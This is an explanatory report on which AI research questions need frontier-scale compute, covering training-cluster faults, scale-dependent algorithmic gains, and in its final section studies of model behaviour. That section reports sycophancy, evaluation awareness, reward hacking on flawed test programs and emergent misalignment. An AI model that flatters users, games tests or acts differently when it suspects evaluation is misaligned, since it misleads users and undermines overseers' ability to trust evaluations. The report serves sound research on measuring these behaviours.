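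Better design can also keep a fault from stopping the job. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes networks with millions of links, where a failed link between a GPU and its nearest switch used to end the job. OpenAI and its partners built a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids any path that loses data. During training, several links a minute sometimes dropped out briefly, with no measurable effect on the job. OpenAI also rebooted four switches during a frontier run without coordinating with the people training the model. Faults still occurred at a rate seen only in very large networks, but they no longer determined how often training stopped.

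### Slow machines and wrong answers

A single slow GPU can slow an entire training job, even if it never fails, because all the other GPUs wait for it. If each GPU independently has a probability *q* of running slowly at any moment, the chance that at least one of *N* is slow is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. When *q* is 1 in 10,000, a job on 8 GPUs is slowed less than 0.1% of the time, a job on 16,000 GPUs 80% of the time, and a job on 100,000 GPUs more than 99.99% of the time. *MCCL* cites research showing that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, long enough to affect hundreds of training steps.

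Machines that run at full speed but give wrong results, because of a hardware fault that triggers no error signal, are more troublesome. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden defects that act only under certain conditions or after enough wear. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that chips with such defects would probably pass manufacturing stress tests. Google estimated that corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta blamed it for six of the Llama 3 interruptions.

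In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

Seven servers out of about 4,000 is roughly 1 in 600, so a small experiment on eight randomly chosen servers would have had about a 1.4% chance of including a bad one.

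### What happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5

In a recorded conversation in 2025, OpenAI staff described training GPT-4.5, a model released that year. Three written summaries cover the conversation: Deciphr AI's machine-made notes with quotations, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*; Weights & Biases' short report, *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*; and Hamamoto's (2026) AI-assisted article, *Behind GPT-4.5*. They agree on the main events, but the technical details are less certain and come mostly from Hamamoto.

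OpenAI's team began work about a year before training started and did several very large preparatory runs, which it called de-risking runs. According to Hamamoto, the team started from GPT-4's design and added changes one at a time, checking that each still helped as the scale grew. A large run six to nine months before the launch tested whether the model and the computing systems worked well together. The final run needed more than one cluster, and OpenAI started it with problems still unsolved.

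More machines brought more failures and more kinds of failure. Hamamoto reports that OpenAI saw types of failure that the hardware's suppliers had never seen. New hardware was also a cause. The staff said that failure rates were high early in the run and fell considerably as they came to understand the hardware. A smaller job on the new chips would have exposed some of those early faults, if OpenAI had been able to get the chips in time.

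The most instructive fault was a software bug. The run kept producing errors that looked like several unrelated problems, and staff voted on the likely cause. The explanation with the fewest votes was correct. The summation function in PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, had a bug that appeared only when certain data triggered a rarely used code path. Deciphr AI quotes the team as saying that one fix removed all the symptoms.

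A bug like this can go unnoticed in small tests. Suppose a GPU hits it once in 100 million training steps. A job on 100,000 GPUs would then hit it about every 1,000 steps, or every 5.6 hours if a step takes 20 seconds. At the same pace, a job on 100 GPUs would hit it once in 230 days, and its engineers might well blame a single crash on hardware. But once someone has found the faulty line and the data that trigger it, a single machine is probably enough to reproduce the bug.

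### What the substitutes catch

The most direct substitute is fault injection, in which engineers cause failures on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures in jobs of a few hundred GPUs each, to test a tool that finds the server responsible when a job hangs. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the remaining cases. Tests like this show whether a system can handle failures its engineers have thought of, so they could not have revealed the PyTorch bug.

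Researchers can also study silent data corruption by injecting faults into small models. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao did this in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), using models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the model, and some made the parameters drift permanently. Others caused brief spikes in the loss, gradients and attention logits, which are also signs of an unstable recipe. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector for suspicious updates and found that recomputing the latest step was an effective remedy.

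The main weakness of error-injection experiments is that the injected errors may not resemble real ones. Most software injection tools use invented patterns of corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) uses a more realistic method, simulating faults in the individual logic gates of a modern data-centre GPU, but this took three million simulator-hours. The results also need careful interpretation because, as *TrainSDC* (2026) reports, the errors that look largest at first are not always the most harmful. Some fade as training continues, while others bias later updates.

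Emulation can find some faults that depend on scale without using any GPUs. Meta's team replaced the GPU parts of its training software with imitations that run on ordinary processors, then ran the rest as if it controlled 100,000 GPUs. In the emulation, groups took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and this step later took the same time on the cluster. Emulation cannot expose faults in the GPU code, and it missed the two delays in the 98,000-GPU test.

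Replaying recorded work helps separate hardware faults from software faults. Salpekar and colleagues ran identical training steps on individual servers, with all randomness switched off, and compared the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others is suspect. Engineers can check each server separately, so the test needs no large job, but it can miss defects that appear only under conditions it does not create. They can also use logs from past runs to forecast lost time, but the gap between 50 and 18 minutes shows that these forecasts may be unreliable for a bigger cluster.

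A small job run for a long time finds independent faults at the same rate per GPU-hour as a large one, but it saves no compute, since 1,000 GPUs need 100 days to match one day on 100,000. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had hardware trouble almost every week, which is enough to practise replacing a broken server. A developer's ordinary experiments also add up to many GPU-hours, so they expose many faulty chips and common bugs. However, these smaller jobs cannot show what happens when 100,000 GPUs stop, reconnect or draw power together.

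### A full-scale test that comes with the run

Some of these faults seem to need an experiment on nearly the whole cluster, because they arise only when all the machines work together. But a developer that trains a frontier model has to operate such a cluster anyway. Meta obtained its list of 419 interruptions without a separate experiment, and OpenAI found the PyTorch bug while training a model it meant to release. Such faults delay the run and take up engineers' time, but learning about them requires little extra experiment compute.

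A single run does not allow a controlled comparison. Salpekar and colleagues tested whether groups of GPUs dropping out and rejoining would make the finished model worse. They could afford only one short experiment at full scale, so they trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs, using 500 billion tokens each. By the usual approximation, that is about 9 × 10^21 FLOP per run, or 1/11,000 of a 10^26 FLOP run. Even when three groups dropped out together for 4,000 steps, the models ended up about as good as those trained without failures. The researchers call it "questionable" whether this holds at full scale, but add that almost no company could afford to repeat the comparison there.

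## Do the most valuable training methods show their worth only at scale?

When a good training method does badly in a small test, researchers drop it and never learn how it would have done in a large run. Nothing alerts them to the mistake, whereas a hardware fault stops the job. There is fairly strong evidence that the advantage of some methods grows with compute, but much weaker evidence that developers needed large runs to find those methods.

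### Compute-equivalent gain at different sizes

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. Researchers usually quote it as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with *C* FLOP, and the new method reaches the same loss with *C*/*f*(*C*). Then *f*(*C*) is the gain at that level of compute. If the reducible losses of the old and new methods are *a* · *C*^(−*b*) and *a*′ · *C*^(−*b*′), then

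*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/*b*′) · *C*^(1 − *b*/*b*′).

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size, so a test at any one size is enough to measure it. On logarithmic axes the two loss curves are then parallel lines, which is the usual picture of software progress according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With both exponents at 0.1, for example, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 7% halves the compute needed to reach a given loss at any size.

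If the new method's exponent is larger in magnitude, its gain grows with compute, so it can do worse than the old method in small runs and better in large ones. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as *C*^(−0.10) and the new method's as 1.2 × *C*^(−0.12), where *C* is compute relative to some reference run.

| Compute (reference run = 1) | New method's reducible loss compared with the old | Compute-equivalent gain |
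|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% higher | 0.22 |
| 100 | 9% higher | 0.47 |
| 9,100 | equal | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9% lower | 2.2 |

At the reference size, the new method needs 4.6 times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss. A team that tested it at that size, or with 100 times the compute, would reject it. Yet the new method would need only about 460,000 units of compute to match a million-unit run of the old one.

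A team can still predict the crossing long before it happens by extending the trend in the new method's disadvantage, which shrinks from 20% to 9% between the first two sizes. But this requires precise measurements. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is 0.5 nats at the reference size, and runs vary by 0.006 nats with the random seed, as they did in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. If the team ran each method once at 1 unit and once at 100 units, it would correctly forecast the winner at a million units about seven times in eight. If it did each run 16 times, it would almost always be right. Those 64 runs would take about 3,200 units of compute, or 0.3% of a million-unit run.

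Repeating runs averages out random variation but not bad tuning. If a poorly chosen learning rate raised the new method's reducible loss by just 3% at 100 units, the forecast advantage at a million units would almost vanish. The forecast also depends on the method keeping the same slope over a 10,000-fold extrapolation, which the small runs cannot guarantee.

### How Transformers pulled ahead of LSTMs

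The best-studied case is the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It uses attention to relate all the tokens in a text to one another at once. Many earlier language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before.

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho's team concluded from the records of hundreds of language models that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling about every eight months. Parker Whitfill later argued that the true figure could be about ten times lower, because compute and measured efficiency tended to rise together.

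Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a model to measure what it contributes, on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation layers in front of each main operation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Training with AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimiser, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding token order by 1.44. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

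Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted total was 3.55 and the measured total was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern model does more harm than the same part did in its original design. The measured totals also depend on how they are calculated. Taking them from individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for the total that includes the step from the LSTM.

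Other research suggests factors of roughly 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together with the 7.9 gives about 76, and 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM's reducible loss fell as *C*^(−0.067) and the modern Transformer's as *C*^(−0.093). By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The loss of an early-style Transformer without the later changes fell as *C*^(−0.089), so those changes barely affected the exponent.

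They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column of the table gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 rule for balancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
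| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements would give a gain of only about 20 times. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenisers, an error in the slopes or many small improvements could explain the difference.

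The gain from the 2022 balancing rule grows for a different reason from the Transformer's. The 2020 rule it is compared with wastes a larger share of compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the 2022 rule is right and calculate how much compute the 2020 rule wastes. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 100 at 10^26. Developers who had corrected the rule at moderate scale would never have seen the larger gains.

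The choice of baseline also changes the apparent rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it does not improve after the first model when compared with ordinary Transformers, if the mixture-of-experts gain is a constant factor of 2. A long record of rapid progress may therefore reflect a few old ideas applied with more and more compute.

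### How far to trust the LSTM comparison

The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20.5 million. By the usual approximation, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of roughly 130,000. Epoch AI objected to an earlier version of the paper, which extended the curves to 10^23 FLOP, because the slopes might change with scale.

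Small errors in the slopes have large effects over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

Tuning is another weakness. Gundlach and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at 11 model sizes, but they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well. Other studies, with different data and tokenisers, have reported Transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, a wider spread than the 0.026 gap between the Transformer and the LSTM. Gundlach and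 colleagues used the same data and tokeniser for both designs, which should remove much of that variation from the comparison.

The study's evidence that methods depend on scale also comes entirely from small runs. The final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. If the measured slopes hold at 10^22 FLOP, these small experiments were enough to show that the Transformer's advantage would keep growing. Otherwise, the estimate that 88% of the gain depends on scale is unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms could do harm at small scale and still help at large scale, but the Transformer was already well ahead in their smallest comparisons.

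### Advantages that grow, stay level or shrink

According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), constant gains are more common than gains that grow with scale, but Transformers and mixture-of-experts models are exceptions. Gundlach and colleagues treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant 2 because such models are hard to test at small sizes. Later studies cited in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* agree that this gain keeps growing with compute, but they estimate it at 7 for 10^22 FLOP and 20 for 10^20. Because the larger estimate is for the smaller budget, the size of the gain is still very uncertain.

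The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of optimiser changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same slope for Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimiser did change the slope in random-feature regression, a simplified setting that theorists use to study scaling. On data with statistics similar to those of natural language, the exponent for how loss fell with model size was about 0.31 for the best optimiser and 0.12 for plain gradient descent. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models, and mention recent evidence that the advantage may weaken with scale.

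Better data may matter less as models grow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, they found a gain of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes, measured on fairly easy benchmarks. They suspect the data gain would be smaller for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of each text matters a great deal, whereas a large one can also learn from weaker text. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering the training data helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until not filtering is best. A team relying on small tests would then choose to filter and make its largest run worse.

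Patel and Han add that better recipes may be valuable mainly because they make larger runs possible, which compute-equivalent gain at a small size does not measure. Query-key normalisation rescued Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, but it might have shown little benefit in a comparison of losses at 8 billion parameters. At that size, only a test for instability would have revealed its value.

### Did researchers need large runs to find these methods?

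Discovering a method, confirming that it works at the intended size and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. The slopes in the previous sections describe the benefit. Developers with larger budgets gain more from a method that saves more compute in larger runs, but a small experiment may have been enough to discover it.

In May 2025, Josephson claimed that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", which would make progress harder for anyone limited to small experiments. He was describing work by his team at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, which Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) present in full in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call a method compute-dependent if it does little good, or even harm, at low compute but brings large benefits at high compute. They put three methods in this class and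 estimated their gains from published results as 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. They classed layer normalisation and rotary encoding (the newer way of encoding token order) as compute-independent, with gains of about 1.7 each.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that the largest advances on the list had started small. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP, or one ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run. He thinks researchers probably noticed their promise in runs 5 to 100 times smaller still, and used the larger ones mainly to check. He considers the important question to be whether experiments that are mostly small can identify methods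 that work at large scale, even if those methods don't work equally well at small scale.

The XLab team's own evidence supports him on the Transformer. They took their estimate of 20 to 50 from the original 2017 paper, in which the Transformer matched or beat the best earlier translation systems. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, compared with 7.7 × 10^19 for the best earlier system on English-to-French translation, so its advantage of more than 20-fold was already clear without a large run. Sanderson and colleagues also say that compute-dependent methods may often be found first in small experiments, and that their label refers to the scale at which most of the benefit appears. Josephson's claim about developing and validating methods therefore goes further than their definition.

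Multi-query attention is also weak evidence for the claim. Its memory savings matter when a finished model generates text, and its 2019 paper reported that generation became about 12 times faster, from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. Training took about the same time as before. Greenblatt points out that the XLab experiment measured training loss, which the method was never meant to improve. He suspects that few people in 2019 cared much about generation speed, which would explain the slow adoption even if showing the method's value didn't require a large experiment.

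### The XLab experiment

Sanderson and colleagues also tested some of the methods themselves, on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Greenblatt criticised an earlier account of these experiments for testing only one supposedly compute-dependent method, multi-query attention. The current preprint reports tests of two such methods.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
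|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods did better in the larger model, as the XLab team expected, but neither had a gain above 1 at either size. A method's move from harmful to neutral does not show that it will become valuable at larger scale. The gains of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell as the model grew, and the combined gain almost halved. Extrapolating that decline would suggest that those methods might be useless in a large model, though developers still use them.

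Each run also lasted only 50,000 steps, although a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 to converge, so the results describe early training. The gains reported for the first two methods conflict with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the team's definition, a method that matches the baseline's final loss within the allotted steps has a gain of at least 1, yet they report 0.96 for sparse attention. Multi-query attention shows the same conflict. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how methods behave as they scale.

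Other evidence for the XLab view is better. Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes but Transformers improved faster with scale, so the curves may cross in that field. Josephson also has a reasonable answer to Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed even though fewer runs now take place at the frontier. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of the H100 chips common in AI data centres, far more than an independent researcher could afford. But he concedes that these medium-sized experiments are probably informative enough to find compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. His position is therefore close to Greenblatt's, and they disagree mainly about how small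 an experiment can be.

Greenblatt concedes that very large advances are probably easier to notice than ordinary ones, so the three examples may make small experiments look more useful than they are. He also thinks developers probably used more compute to develop the modern versions of these methods, and he finds it plausible that the secret methods of leading companies are harder to predict from small runs.

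### The compute behind methods in use today

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers a broader sample, 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in all the experiments in the original paper. The table compares some of his totals with a run of 10^26 FLOP.

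| Innovation | Year | Compute for all the paper's experiments (FLOP) | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1/2,500,000 |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1/1,000,000 |
| Grouped-query attention, a relative of multi-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1/52,000 |
| The 2022 rule for balancing parameters and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1/950 |
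| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1/840 |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1/260 |

Since these are totals, the largest single run behind each innovation was usually smaller. About half of the innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount, because they change how chips carry out a calculation without changing its result. But some of those nine needed many chips at once. One method for spreading work across chips was developed with access to hardware equivalent to about 350 H100s.

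The compute behind the rest grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett calculates that, if the trend continues, the median for such innovations will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is 10 to 100 times less than frontier models used in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If both trends are right, the compute used in the published research behind a typical innovation has shrunk relative to the largest training runs by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This is evidence against the idea that experiments must grow in step with frontier runs, though the 36 innovations come from only two developers' models.

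Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and preliminary tests that never reached a published paper, as well as any follow-up work at a larger scale. He could not count the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute than they needed because they had it. Barnett expects that tighter limits would push them towards smaller experiments, and perhaps towards methods that work at that scale. His figures are therefore a rough estimate of the compute that published discoveries used, not the minimum they required.

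### The cost of checking, and the methods nobody found

Two entries in Barnett's list show how much compute it can take to confirm a method that someone else has published. DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test Fill-in-Middle, a way to train models to complete a gap in a text, while the original paper used 6.6 × 10^22. It used 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP on its own version of multi-token prediction, a little under half of the original total. Both tests used compute of the same order of magnitude as the original research, and less than 1/500 of a 10^26 FLOP run.

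A confirming run can also reveal faults unrelated to whether the method saves compute. Moonshot discovered the exploding attention logits in its trial of Muon. A developer has to confirm that a method is efficient and that it is safe to use at scale, and can do both in the same medium-sized trial.

Neither Barnett's list nor Greenblatt's examples can include a method that researchers abandoned after it failed in a small test. If most people test ideas in small runs, the methods that become famous will be those that looked good there. Small experiments may therefore have missed many methods that would work at scale, even though they led to nearly all the known successes. But nobody has shown that many such missed methods exist.

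Larger experiments would make some of these methods easier to notice. Forethought gives the example of a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026. At current scale, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a margin that researchers could hardly miss. In a small run, the same careless version might lose to a well-tuned LSTM. A team with little compute would have to compensate by tuning more carefully and measuring more precisely.

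Developers could look for missed methods by measuring the slopes of ideas they had already rejected. In the invented example at the start of this section, testing one rejected method took 16 runs at 1 unit of compute and 16 at 100 units, or about 1,600 units in total. If results for the standard method already existed, the compute for a million-unit frontier run could test about 600 rejected methods. These tests would still miss any method whose curve begins to steepen only beyond 100 units, and each method would need careful tuning at both sizes, which could easily take more compute than the test itself.

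## Which questions about model behaviour need a frontier model?

A model's behaviour is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it agrees with a user who is wrong or cheats on a test. Skill generally improves with training compute, but some studies found more misbehaviour in larger models and others found less. A small model can therefore be a poor guide to how a frontier model will behave. However, researchers can answer most questions about behaviour by testing an existing model, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

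### Trends that reversed

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Early measurements suggested that it grew with model size. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports tests of Google's PaLM models on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion one. Training the models to follow instructions also increased it.

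Later studies found the opposite. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score pictures and found a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy, though the reported significance level implies only about six models. *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly social cues in a prompt changed a model's answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed too much for size alone to explain the results.

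*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) offers one reason for the conflict. GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-5.1 attempted 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 gave in to the hint 8 times and GPT-3.5 never did, although GPT-3.5 solved far fewer problems (43% compared with 76%). On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer. A small model that never misbehaves on a hard task may therefore lack the skill to do so.

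Trends in model behaviour can also reverse with a fairly small increase in scale. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes a public contest that found 11 datasets on which larger models did worse. In some, the models repeated memorised text instead of following instructions, and in others they imitated undesirable patterns in their training data. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results on the same tasks for PaLM models trained with up to five times as much compute as the contest's largest models. Performance fell with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. Extrapolating the contest's trends to five times the compute would therefore have been wrong for most of these tasks, although PaLM also differed from the contest models in ways other than size.

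Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The size of the gap is not surprising, since the researchers chose problems on which larger models did worse. These problems made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark.

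### Recognising a test

Safety tests are less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to detect a test evaluation awareness. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured it in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and recorded the numbers the model computed internally. They then used the average difference between the two sets of numbers as a probe to classify new prompts.

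Chaudhary and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores rose with model size along a power law, and they proposed using this trend to forecast larger models. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, and suspected that those models had seen test questions during training.

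*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes in each family and included Qwen. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. The table shows some of his results.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
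|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |

The largest Gemma model was the worst at telling tests from ordinary use, and Qwen's scores went up and down. The two measures also gave conflicting results, since the Qwen model with the best probe score did slightly worse than guessing when asked. Forecasting a frontier model's evaluation awareness from small models would require knowing which measure matters and which family the frontier model resembles.

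How often a model mentions the test or acts on it matters in practice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used another model to check the output of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The paper also cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator found this problem by testing the finished frontier model, and tests of the six open models would not have revealed it.

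### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained models of several sizes by reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a flawed test program that the models could fool. In the model with 14 billion parameters, the share of solutions that cheated rose to about 65% late in training. Beigi and colleagues also observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the test program and how to satisfy it.

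Among released models, the more capable ones often cheat less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on visible and hidden tests in long coding tasks and finds smaller gaps for stronger models, though every model has one. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than other models on ambiguous problems. Beigi and colleagues rewarded every model for cheating, whereas companies probably try to train it out. Whether a model cheats probably depends on both its ability to find exploits and how its training affects its use of them.

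The best evidence that training matters comes from comparing two models of the same size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same 671-billion-parameter pretrained model as R1-Zero, cheated only 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman notes that the rest of their post-training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference.

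A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks can also mislead. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and *EvilGenie* could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder problems instead of declining. Cheating rates also depend on how easy it is to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), two of five models cheated at a word game every time the solution was easy to find, and never when it was better hidden. For reasons like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, does not infer a general effect of model size from cheating rates measured on different models.

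Small experiments can give the wrong answer about which training method is safest for a larger model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several reinforcement learning algorithms on models that handle images and text. An algorithm called DAPO had one of the highest cheating rates (67.2%) at 2 billion parameters but the lowest (45.5%) at 8 billion.

### Misbehaviour reproduced in small models

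In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, and it did not appear when the training code was secure. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later that year, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, using different training data such as harmful medical advice.

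University researchers can study a phenomenon on one chip if it is the same in small models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and on secure code, then compared the models' answers to 240 prompts. Only two open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. The smallest models barely changed. With harmful medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 open models became misaligned, and the effect was still stronger in larger ones (its correlation with size was 0.90, compared with 0.67 for insecure code).

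The threshold of 200 billion parameters is uncertain, because few models were that large and Betley and colleagues saw a strong effect at 32 billion. But the choice of training data clearly matters more in small models. Training on medical advice is also a less demanding test, since many of the prompts concern harm and safety. A model trained to give dangerous medical advice may need to generalise very little to answer them badly.

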